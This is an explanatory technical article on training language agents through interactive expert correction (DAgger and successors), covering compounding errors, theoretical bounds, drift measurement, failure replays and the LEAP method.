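# Interactive expert correction for language agents in long multi-step tasks

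## Why agents trained on good examples go off course, and the idea behind DAgger

Interactive expert correction trains language agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. The agent attempts the task itself, a person or a stronger model supplies the right action in the situations it reaches, and the agent then trains on those corrections. The method is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. It descends from DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2011 and tested on video games. DAgger addresses a problem that arises whenever a learner's actions determine what it faces next.

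### A bug fix, turn by turn

Much of the research on correcting language agents uses software repair as its task. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one repair to yamllint, a program that checks configuration files for errors. A user had reported that yamllint still checked every file when given a list of file patterns to skip. The agent receives this report and a copy of the code, and has to find the fault, edit the code and submit the change.

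The agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model sends it a text containing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that searches the files for a word. The software runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Here, a turn means one such cycle, as it does in most papers on training agents, although Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange from a user's message to the final answer. The accumulated text is called the context. It contains everything the agent has read and written so far in the task, and it is the input for the next turn. In Codex, each new input normally begins with the previous one, unaltered.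 Codex replaces the text with a condensed version only when it grows too long.

A rollout is a complete attempt, from bug report to submitted change, and its trajectory is the record of its turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* that rollouts by the small models they trained typically ended within about 40 turns, while Lauffer and colleagues put the longest repairs at up to 80.

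In the yamllint repair, the student, a 32-billion-parameter model in training, works for the first 29 turns. The expert, a stronger model from Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then takes over. If the expert had worked alone from the start, its trajectory would be a demonstration.

The student begins sensibly by listing the Python files, searching them for the word "ignore" and finding that config.py handles the setting. It then pages through config.py and two neighbouring files in blocks of 50 lines, and rereads two of them from the top. The faulty check, in lines 114 to 119 of config.py, accepts a single piece of text but rejects a list. The student displays those lines at least twice but does nothing with them, and after 29 turns it has not edited any files. The expert reads to the end of config.py, identifies the fault, writes a script that reproduces it, edits the code and runs the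 project's tests, which pass.

The usual benchmark for these agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public code repositories, with human-checked problem statements and tests. An agent solves a task if its code change passes hidden tests.

### Copying the expert, and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train the student. The expert produces demonstrations, and training makes the student more likely to write what the expert wrote. A 40-turn demonstration yields 40 training examples, each pairing the context before a turn with the expert's reasoning and action at that turn. For language models, this is a case of supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on inputs paired with the outputs its developers want. Developers often keep only the demonstrations that end in success. Li and colleagues ran their expert on 2,338 repair tasks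 and kept the 684 trajectories whose final code passed the tests.

Every context in this training data comes from the expert's own work. A competent expert seldom reads the same two files over and over, so the data contain few or no examples of what to do after an agent has done so. This gap between the situations seen in training and those the student reaches when it acts for itself is called covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). Most of machine learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. That assumption fails here because the student's earlier actions affect its later inputs. One mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely, so errors compound.

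In a language agent, a mistake can cause the shift in two ways. It can change the environment. For example, an edit to the wrong file leaves the code worse than before, and later tests fail for a new reason. It also changes the context, since the mistaken action, the reasoning behind it and the tool's reply all stay in the input to every later turn. If the agent undoes the edit, that step is added to the input too, whereas a car that drifts towards the verge and steers back has an ordinary road in view again. The yamllint student shows the second effect almost in isolation, because its code at turn 29 was exactly as it had been at turn 1 and everything that had gone wrong was in the context.

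Lauffer and colleagues measured how quickly students' trajectories diverge from an expert's. The students had been trained by behaviour cloning to imitate the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten repair tasks and used a separate model to convert the whole context at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then computed a statistical distance between the students' contexts and the expert's. This distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and kept climbing after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own trajectories stayed very low. Because the measure reflects any difference, including a sound but unusual route to the fix, it shows that the students' contexts shift away from the expert's but not that the shift is harmful.

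Li and colleagues instead looked at the student's choices. They had a student with 4 billion parameters work through 100 tasks, and compared the probabilities that the student and the expert assigned to each token (a word or piece of one) in the contexts the student had reached. Early in behaviour cloning, the gap between the two shrank from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, on a scale where zero means full agreement. With more training on demonstrations, it widened again to about 0.126, so the student was becoming slightly worse at imitating the expert in the contexts it reached.

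### A model's own errors as input

Old mistakes in the context may do damage in themselves, apart from any effect of the context being unfamiliar. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this question in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs almost no thought. Each model received a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers then altered the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an old error could not lower the score by simple arithmetic. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models coped better with a long, error-free history, and those with more than 200 billion parameters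 coped nearly perfectly, but size did not protect models against a history full of mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues found an exception. Qwen3 models that wrote out reasoning before each answer did not perform worse even when every earlier answer was wrong. The paper offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text in the style in which it began, or the models may have benefited because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the context. If the second reason is right, agents that carry earlier reasoning from one tool call to the next, as Codex does, may lose some of this protection.

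Evidence from somewhat newer models is less reassuring. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the chat history of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (with an allowance for reasoning), and reported performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In small models, going from one repeated mistake to five reduced performance by at least another 14%. Nobody pointed out the errors in these conversations, whereas an agent repairing software gets failing tests and error messages back. Such feedback may help, though Sinha and colleagues report the same weakness in agents that do interact with an environment, including ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation where an agent does chores by typing commands.

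### How DAgger works

The remedy predates language agents by more than a decade. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that cloning lets errors compound and proposed to hand control over gradually, with the expert acting at first and the learner taking on more of the work in later rounds. They gave two algorithms. One trained a separate policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) for every time step, which is impractical in long tasks. The other ended with a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds, including the poor ones. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out in the follow-up, keeps the idea of learning over several rounds and produces a single policy. Applied to an agent that repairs software, it runs like this:

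1. In round i, the expert and the current student work through a batch of tasks together. At each turn the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ (beta) and the student chooses it otherwise, so the acting policy is the mixture βᵢ · expert + (1 − βᵢ) · studentᵢ. In the first round β is normally 1, and the batch consists of plain demonstrations.
2. The expert labels every situation visited, which means giving the action it would take there. It does this at the turns where the student acted too. At those turns the environment responds to the student's action, and the expert's answer serves only as training data.
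3. The new pairs of situation and label join the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. The student trains again on the whole collection.
5. β goes down and the next round begins. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever student does best on a validation test.

Suppose the yamllint student has just opened the same file for the second time. Under DAgger, the expert's label for that context might be to stop reading and write a script that reproduces the fault. The rollout continues with the student's own action, and the expert labels each context that follows. The student is then retrained on data that include the difficult situations it gets into, along with the expert's action for getting out of each one. Data from situations that the current student reaches are called on-policy. Later rounds add the difficult situations that the improved student reaches, and because the old data are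 kept, retraining doesn't simply replace earlier lessons with new ones.

The weight β is there because early students perform badly and, acting alone, would fill the data with situations that a better student will never meet. The theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds approach zero. A developer can shrink β by a constant factor each round (βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1) or set it to zero after the first round, which Ross and colleagues found often works best. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the score was the distance travelled along stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, halving β each round gave 3,030 and setting it to zero after the first round gave 2,980. With p = 0.9, the expert stayed in control too long, and the student was still improving when the experiment stopped after 20 rounds.

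The same experiments show that extra demonstrations can fail to correct a cloned player's mistakes. The expert in the Mario game was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position, and its score levelled off however much expert play the researchers added. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, more laps of good driving did not reduce the number of falls from the track either, since the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger had produced a driver that never fell, while the 2010 mixture method's driver still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. On a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, the gain was modest, from 83.6% of letters correct to 85.5%. In that task, the model's previous guess supplied only a small part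 of the next input. By contrast, when a language agent is deep into a repair, nearly everything in its context is either its own text or the output of its own commands.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the main alternative to DAgger that also learns from the student's own rollouts. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it according to an automatic check on the result, such as whether the tests pass, so no expert is needed. But the check typically produces one result for a whole rollout of 40 turns, without showing which turns were responsible, whereas each DAgger label applies to a particular turn.

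### What one mistake costs

The classical argument for DAgger compares two upper bounds. Let T be the number of turns, and let J be the expected total cost of a rollout, with each turn costing between 0 and 1. For behaviour cloning,

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the probability that the student departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert reaches. Roughly, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε, and a mistake can spoil at most T turns. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

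For DAgger, leaving aside a constant that does not grow with T,

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The symbol ε now means the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected over the rounds, including those that students reached by their own mistakes. That set is harder, so this ε may be larger than the ε for cloning. The new quantity u is the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action afterwards.

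The proof starts from a rollout in which the expert takes every turn, then hands the turns to the student one at a time from the beginning. Each handover adds cost only if the student would act differently from the expert at that turn. This happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u, so the T handovers add at most uTε in total.

Suppose a student makes a mistake on 1% of the turns in a 50-turn task. If it never recovers, the probability that it is off course at turn t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 10.9 turns off course. About 60% of rollouts contain no mistake, and the rest spend an average of about 28 turns off course. If the student instead repairs each mistake at the next turn, the average over all rollouts is 50 × 0.01, or 0.5 turns. For the same numbers, the T²ε bound is 25 and the uTε bound, with u equal to 1, is 0.5. Doubling the task to 100 turns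 raises the average to about 37 turns without recovery, but only to 1 with it.

Both agents in this example make new mistakes at the same rate and differ only in their ability to recover. Lowering the mistake rate also helps. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula for a model that never corrects itself. According to this formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and 99.5% accuracy raises that to about 138 steps. Each further doubling achieved this way requires halving the mistake rate again.

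DAgger's advantage depends on u, which is a property of the task and the expert, not of the student. An agent that opens the wrong file loses about one turn. If it deletes the only copy of the data a task needs, it may lose all the remaining turns, in which case u is close to T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. A label also can't help much in a situation the expert can't recover from.

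DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, and an expert must label every turn of every rollout. It also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have. For language agents, the two formulas therefore only suggest where corrections should help. Later theory has also disputed how often cloning incurs the T² penalty.

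## Deciding whether corrections are the right remedy

Corrections take longer to collect than demonstrations because the student must run first and the expert must then read everything it did. They are worth the extra time only when the student fails because of situations its own actions created. Theorists disagree about how often that happens, but developers can check for it in their own agent before collecting any corrections.

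### The case for more demonstrations

The T² bound for behaviour cloning starts from a fixed error rate per turn. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from a fixed number of demonstrations instead and reach a much more favourable result. Suppose that training chooses among M possible policies, that the expert's policy is one of them, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Training on n demonstrations then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

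J(student) ≤ J(expert) + 8R·log(2M/δ)/n,

where R is the most that a whole rollout can cost. The number of turns has dropped out. If the only cost is failing the task, R is 1, and by this bound an 80-turn task needs no more demonstrations than an 8-turn one. If every turn can cost up to 1, R equals T and the penalty grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger.

The proof compares whole trajectories instead of single turns, using the chance that student and expert disagree anywhere in the task. This chance is the same whether the expert or the student is acting, because both produce the same rollout until they first disagree. An error rate measured on demonstrations therefore carries over to the student's own rollouts, with no increase for the change of situations. After a disagreement, the proof assumes the worst case, a loss of R, so training must keep disagreements rare. The logarithmic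 loss, the usual choice for language models, penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Logarithms add up over turns, so minimising this loss means finding the policy that makes the recorded whole trajectories most probable.

The two bounds are consistent because they hold different quantities fixed. If the error rate is fixed at 1% per turn, going from 50 turns to 100 raises the chance of at least one mistake from 39% to 63%. If the number of demonstrations is fixed instead, longer tasks also give the same network more labelled turns to learn from, so the bound on the chance of a mistake does not change.

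Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this in general. They constructed problems with only two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which every algorithm, even one that can consult the expert during the task, falls short of the expert by at least a constant times T/n. This holds even though no single mistake loses more than 1. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, the cloned student's shortfall, scaled to the task's length, did not grow as the task got longer.

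Most of the assumptions suit a language agent. Supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic loss, and a pass-or-fail score bounds the total reward. The agent also uses one network at every turn, whereas DAgger keeps its advantage over cloning when each time step has a separate policy. A language model samples its actions, so it may act differently in the same situation, but a second version of the theorem covers experts that do this. In that version, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, and interaction still brings no general gain.

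A small student breaks the realizability assumption, which requires that the student could in principle reproduce the expert's policy exactly. A 4-billion-parameter student very probably cannot reproduce a 30-billion-parameter expert's policy exactly, nor can a 32-billion-parameter student reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of this case to others.

### When the student cannot match the expert

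The length penalty returns when realizability fails, meaning that the student cannot match the expert. The student can then at best match the closest policy within its reach. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how many times worse than that policy the student can be. With next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, this factor grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of the method limits the factor to roughly the length of the text, and no objective of the same type can do better. Other methods could avoid the growth in principle, but the researchers found that these methods face a trade-off between data and computation.

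A mismatch between expert and student can hurt cloning even in a single-turn task. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert that solves every problem, but mostly in ways the student cannot reproduce. In software repair, a strong model might see the fault on first reading, while a small one would have to add print statements and run the code several times. If the expert works in the slower way in only one demonstration out of 100, the student can learn little from the other 99. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in inverse proportion to the share the student can reproduce. Interaction avoids this shortage because the student makes its own attempts and the expert only has to assess them.

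The expert's assessments must rate successful attempts above failed ones, though, and even a capable expert's may not. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student under two different 7-billion-parameter experts. Its average score on a competition-mathematics benchmark rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one expert, but only to 27.1% with the other. Both runs used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the expert scores each token by how likely the expert would have been to write it.

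The same paper tests the realizable case directly. The researchers improved a small model with reinforcement learning and used the improved version as the expert for the original. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning brought the student up to the expert's level, and on-policy distillation added neither accuracy nor speed. Cloning a far stronger outside model on school mathematics left the student well short of it. No student learned interactively from that stronger model, so the experiments show cloning failing under a mismatch but don't show interaction succeeding. The paper relies on its theory and earlier studies for that claim. The tasks also required only single answers, without tools.

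Interaction may also help when the expert is noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume an expert that usually acts well but takes a random action with probability η at each turn, and a student that should match the expert without the noise. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow roughly as (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of turns. With noise on 5% of turns, this factor is about 13 for a 50-turn task and about 170 for a 100-turn task. If the student can ask the noisy expert about the situations it reaches itself, the requirement grows only as a power of T.

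The two 2026 papers differ on whether on-policy distillation beats cloning when student and expert share an architecture. Sriraman and colleagues start from the observation that it does, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no benefit. Noise could explain the difference, but Sriraman and colleagues added heavy noise in their own experiments. They randomly corrupted 20% of the expert's steps in a modular addition task, and in school mathematics they used a sampling temperature of 4, far above normal use.

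### Counting the cost per label

Foster and colleagues measure expert input in whole trajectories, so labelling all 50 turns of a student's rollout counts the same as giving one 50-turn demonstration. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled turns. Their version of DAgger runs the student, picks one situation at random from the rollout, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the student before running it again. Fifty labels can then come from 50 rollouts by successive versions of the student. The turns of a single rollout all come from the same version, and consecutive turns resemble each other.

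Let C be the price of one such label relative to one turn of a demonstration, and let u be, as before, the largest loss a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Ignoring constants, N labels give an excess loss of about uT·log(M)/N. The same money buys CN/T demonstrations, for which the bound from Foster and colleagues is RT·log(M)/(CN). Interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u.

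In a pass-or-fail task, R is 1. If no wrong action lowers the expert's chance of finishing the job by more than 5 percentage points, u is 0.05, and labels are the better purchase as long as they cost much less than 20 times as much as demonstrated turns. If a single wrong action can ruin the task, u is 1 and the advantage disappears, because C is at least 1. Since u describes the worst possible mistake, one destructive command available to the agent voids the guarantee, no matter how rarely the student would use it.

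The guarantee assumes a deterministic expert whom the student can match, so it does not apply to small students that can't. It also ignores the time and compute that rollouts take when the student is an agent that has to start a container and run a test suite. In four simulated robot-control tasks with 1,000 steps each, Li and Zhang found that their method often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

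Their analysis of combining demonstrations with corrections is closer to what developers of language agents do. They describe an agent that walks along a cliff edge, with a safe slope beside it and a resting place where an agent that does not know the way out stays trapped. Expert demonstrations cover the edge but not the resting place, because the expert never goes there. A learner that relies on interaction alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen enough of the edge. Starting from demonstrations and adding a handful of corrections solves the problem with a small fraction of the expert effort that either method needs alone. The example is artificial, but it supports a sensible default of cloning first and then checking whether the cloned agent gets stuck in situations the demonstrations never covered.

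### Measuring drift

None of these theorems covers a small language model that calls tools for 50 turns, so a developer has to measure. The cheapest measurement compares the contexts that the student reaches with those of the expert. The measure that Lauffer and colleagues used for this is the Fréchet distance. It treats each group of contexts, once converted into numbers, as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with mean m and covariance matrix S, and combines the gap between the centres with the difference in spread:

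d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½).

The researchers fitted each cloud to ten rollouts and averaged the distance over all pairs of student and expert clouds. Ten points are too few to estimate the spread of a cloud in 4,096 dimensions well, so the distance is meaningful only when compared with the baseline distance between subsets of the expert's own rollouts. The useful result is the turn at which the student's curve starts to rise steeply above that baseline, around turn 10 for these students.

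A developer with access to the expert's token probabilities can measure disagreement directly. Li and colleagues used the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ student(token) · log [student(token) / expert(token)],

averaged over the contexts in the student's own rollouts. It is large when the student favours tokens that the expert considers improbable. This is the gap that shrank and then widened again under cloning. Under their version of DAgger it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Corrections thus removed the rise but did not push the figure below 0.10, and the remaining disagreement may reflect the student's size. The calculation requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and many commercial models do not release the necessary probabilities.

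Overfitting could also explain the late rise in divergence under cloning. A student that trains for long on 684 demonstrations may memorise them and become a worse imitator everywhere. A developer can check this by computing the same divergence on demonstrations held back from training. If it rises there too, the student is overfitting, and more varied demonstrations should help. If it rises only in the student's own rollouts, covariate shift is the more likely cause.

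Drift alone does not justify corrections, because an agent can work quite differently from its expert and still finish the job. Zhang and colleagues used competition mathematics problems to compare DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output. The distributions of answer length differed by 30% on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the two models used the word "wait" at rates 29 points apart, but their success rates differed by only 5.5 points.

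### Replaying failures with one action changed

A developer can test whether a departure did harm by going back to it, changing it and letting the student continue. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this in ALFWorld, the text-only household simulation, as groundwork for a training method. It ran three Qwen3 models, with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, on 140 tasks with a limit of 30 turns. ALFWorld includes a planning program that has access to the full state of the house and can compute the shortest remaining path to success from any point. The paper defines a pivotal mistake as an action that lengthens this path or makes the task unsolvable. For example, an agent asked to heat an egg makes a pivotal mistake when it picks up a tomato, because it must then put the tomato down first.

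Of the 262 failed rollouts, 155 (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. The first one typically came between turns 8 and 12, and the models then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering. The researchers replayed the 8-billion-parameter model's 72 failures of this kind from the first pivotal mistake under five conditions, four to eight times each.

| What the researchers changed | Replays that succeeded | 95% interval |
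|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 4–13% |
| The student chose again at the pivotal turn | 7% | 2–12% |
| The planner chose the action at one later turn | 17% | 8–28% |
| The planner chose the action at the pivotal turn | 59% | 48–70% |
| The mistake stood, and the planner chose the next two actions | 58% | 48–69% |

The control conditions rule out simpler explanations. Letting the student choose again did not help. It gave the wrong action a median probability of 0.999, so the mistakes were not bad luck in sampling. One expert action at an arbitrary later point helped only a little, so the timing of the help mattered. Most of these mistakes were reversible, since two guided turns after the mistake worked about as well as preventing it. Corrections are a suitable remedy because they show the student the way back to the path, which it could not find by itself, and it could generally finish the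 task from there.

Most environments have no planner. In software repair, the expert can do the planner's job by reading the failed trajectory, proposing the turn that went wrong and supplying a better action. The developer restores the code as it was at that turn, inserts the action and lets the student continue. If the expert has picked the wrong turn, the replay will tend to understate what correction can achieve. All 420 recorded ALFWorld rollouts gave the same result when replayed, but a repository that depends on network access or the time of day may not, so the condition in which nothing changes is essential. The full design requires between 1,400 and 2,900 short replays. With 72 failures, the intervals are still about 20 points wide, which is enough to separate 58% from 8% but not to detect a modest effect.

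The definition of a pivotal mistake misses agents that stall. The student in the yamllint repair read the same files for 29 turns without editing anything, so the shortest route to a fix was the same length at turn 29 as at turn 1. Stalling is common. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures of their 32-billion-parameter student, and of the failures in which the student never submitted a change, 58% ended in a loop. In ALFWorld, 120 steps of on-policy distillation cut failures without a pivotal mistake by 21 percentage points and failures with one by only 2, so stalling and pivotal mistakes may need different remedies.

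The other gap is the effect of old mistakes that stay in the context. The ALFWorld agents saw only the last five turns, so a mistake soon dropped out of view and did its damage mainly through the state of the house. A software agent usually keeps its whole history. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors lowers accuracy even when the environment is intact, and Nam and colleagues still found this weakness in models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two guided turns might therefore achieve less in software repair than they did in the household tasks. A developer can test this by adding a condition that keeps the files as they are but replaces the history with a short, accurate summary. If the student then succeeds without any expert action, the old history was the obstacle.

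### When errors begin and when they become visible

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest published record of how failures unfold in tool use. It covers 1,794 runs by command-line agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a build. The runs span 89 tasks, seven models released in 2025 (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), and three agent programs. The agent failed in 1,184 runs. For each of these, a language model drafted notes, and two people then read the whole trajectory and identified three steps: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never got back on course, and the step at which a sign of trouble first appeared.

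The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point of no return, and about 16 for the first visible sign. But within a single run, the point of no return typically came just one step after the error, although in 239 runs the gap was longer than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent treated it as successful. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory, and every step looked normal until step 23, when the version-control program reported that no repository was there.

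Errors were almost as common in successful runs, 71% of which contained at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but before the point of no return the agent reacted to at least one of them in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. If stronger experts behave similarly, demonstrations that pass their tests still often contain errors, which supports the noisy-expert argument. They often contain recoveries too, but from the expert's errors, which may be quite unlike the student's.

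Zhao and colleagues call a run "unrecoverable" if the agent did not recover, and they acknowledge that recovery might have been possible. The ALFWorld replays suggest that it often is. Those agents also went about 20 turns after their mistake without recovering, yet two well-chosen actions rescued more than half of the replays.

The timing of errors and drift also suggests what the corrections should contain. Decisive errors came at step 7 in the command-line runs and between turns 8 and 12 in ALFWorld, while the software students' contexts began to diverge sharply from the expert's at about turn 10. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it is consistent with the student making its first serious mistake in a fairly ordinary situation and reaching unfamiliar ones afterwards. If so, covariate shift would explain the student's failure to recover better than it explains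 the first mistake, and a data set that labelled only the mistake would leave out recovery, which demonstrations cannot show.

### Reading the results

The tests point to different remedies:

| Pattern | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The student already departs from the expert on held-out demonstrations | More demonstrations, or more varied ones; a larger student if that fails |
| The student agrees with the expert there but not in its own rollouts, and a few guided turns after a mistake rescue many failures | Corrections that include the turns after the mistake |
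| Replacing the mistake rescues the run, but guidance after it does not | Expert labels at the turn of the mistake, and a backup or undo command |
| The student often succeeds when it merely chooses again | Several attempts per task, or reinforcement learning |
| The expert itself cannot finish the task, even from the start | Better tools, a repaired environment or another expert |
| The student stalls, and a higher turn limit, more room for text or a summarised history rescues it | A longer or better-managed context |

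When the student and expert are versions of the same model, the results of Zhang and colleagues favour demonstrations from the outset, and corrections are justified only if the replays strongly support them. A much smaller student is a better candidate for corrections, but its size alone is not enough to decide. If the student cannot finish the task even after several guided turns, but the expert can from the same point, the student lacks skill at ordinary work as well as at recovery, and corrections of two or three turns will not teach it to do the ordinary work.

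Several failure patterns usually occur together, so each one's share of all runs matters more than its share of a subgroup. Li and colleagues had a language model assign a cause to every failure of their DAgger-trained student with 4 billion parameters. Among runs that ended without a submission, 57.5% had overflowed the context, so they call long-context capacity the main remaining bottleneck. But only 2.1% of all runs ended without a submission, so a longer context could have rescued little more than 1% of all runs. In about 45% of all runs, the student submitted the wrong solution. Before any training, context overflow ended about 14% of all runs, so a longer context would have been worth trying then.

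A developer who cannot run replays can use the causes that Zhao and colleagues assigned to their 1,184 failures as a rough starting estimate. About 9% began with an obstacle in the environment, which training data cannot remove. In 24%, the agent lacked knowledge of a tool or subject, and the natural remedy is documentation or demonstrations. In another 9%, it chose a reasonable plan but carried it out badly. In the largest group, 58%, the agent had the necessary information available but ignored, forgot or misread it, most often by acting on an unchecked assumption. Corrections are most likely to help with these failures, because an expert who reads the same context can point to the missed evidence. Only a replay can show whether the agent would then have finished the task.

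## Choosing the expert: a stronger model, a person, or a helper with extra information

In the ALFWorld replays, a planning program that could see the whole house supplied the right actions. Few real tasks come with such a program, so corrections usually come from a stronger language model, a person, or a helper with information that the student lacks. The helper is often a language model, sometimes a copy of the student, that has the solution in its prompt.

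### What each expert can supply

For each turn, an expert may supply an action, text that explains that action or critiques the student's, and the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote.

| Expert | Can supply | Needs | Unreliable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, used through its provider | Actions and text; often no token probabilities | The student's context | Contexts full of errors it would not make itself |
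| Stronger model with downloadable weights | Actions, text and token probabilities | The context, and hardware to run the model | The same contexts; its probabilities may be a worse guide than its actions |
| Person | Actions and short explanations | A readable record of the rollout, and time to read it | Very long contexts |
| Helper with extra information | Whatever the underlying model can supply | The context, plus a solution, test or hidden state for every training task | Turns where the right action depends on facts the student cannot know |

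Human demonstrations often record actions without the reasons for them. The demonstrations for WebShop, a simulated online shop, show what people clicked but not why. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) had GPT-4o write a reason for each action, using only what had been visible up to that turn. The student then learns from these reconstructed reasons, which may differ from what the person was thinking.

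Critiques can teach more than corrected actions. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models on WebShop and on customer-service tasks from the τ²-Bench benchmark. Their expert, Gemma 4 31B, marked the wrong turns in each student's rollouts and wrote a critique and a better action for each of those turns. Students trained on both scored an average of 8.4 percentage points higher than students trained on the better actions alone. One of the eight comparisons showed a 27-point gain, and the other seven averaged 5.6. Students trained on the critiques without the corrected actions also beat the action-only students in all eight comparisons.

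Training on token probabilities normally requires the expert and student to share a token vocabulary, but *Allspark* (2026) mentions newer variants that work across different vocabularies.

### LEAP: an expert with the answer in its prompt

Correcting a student can be harder than doing the task. If the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, the expert has to take it out before heating the right one. Choudhury and Sodhi's method, LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), makes the expert's job easier by giving it privileged information, which the student never sees.

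The hidden information can come from a simulator, the scoring criteria or human annotations. In ALFWorld, it includes the objects the task requires, their locations and the best sequence of actions. In WebShop, it includes the required attributes, the price limit and an example of a suitable product. In InterCode Bash, where the agent types commands to find and change files, it is the correct command.

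LEAP starts with a student trained by behaviour cloning, then follows DAgger's rounds of attempting, labelling and retraining. The expert labels only failed rollouts. For each one, it receives the whole trajectory, the actions available at each turn and the hidden information, which the student does not have. It summarises the student's mistakes and writes an improved reason and action for each turn, except in WebShop, where it corrects only the turns that clearly need it.

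The expert's prompt requires each reason to rest on what the student had seen by that turn and to offer a general principle, without revealing the hidden information. The action must also be one that was available.

The expert was GPT-4o. In the table, "GPT-4o alone" is the same model doing the tasks with neither training nor hidden information.

| Environment and student | After cloning | Best student after LEAP | GPT-4o alone |
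|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (average score), Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| InterCode Bash, Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

Three of the four students matched or passed the unaided expert, though they may not have matched the expert that corrected them, which had extra information. On ALFWorld, much of the advantage came from searching efficiently. The student had learned where this simulation tends to put objects, while GPT-4o relied on internet text about where people keep them. That part of the gain may not carry over to other environments.

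The result also depended on how the hidden information was used and how the student was trained. When GPT-4o used the information to produce demonstrations instead of corrections, a student trained to imitate them completed only 42.5% of the ALFWorld tasks. It averaged 8.4 actions when it succeeded, which was quick, but it had never seen a failed search and often could not recover from one. Direct preference optimisation, which teaches the student to prefer the corrected turn to its own, reached only about 71% after one round, compared with 91% for ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections.

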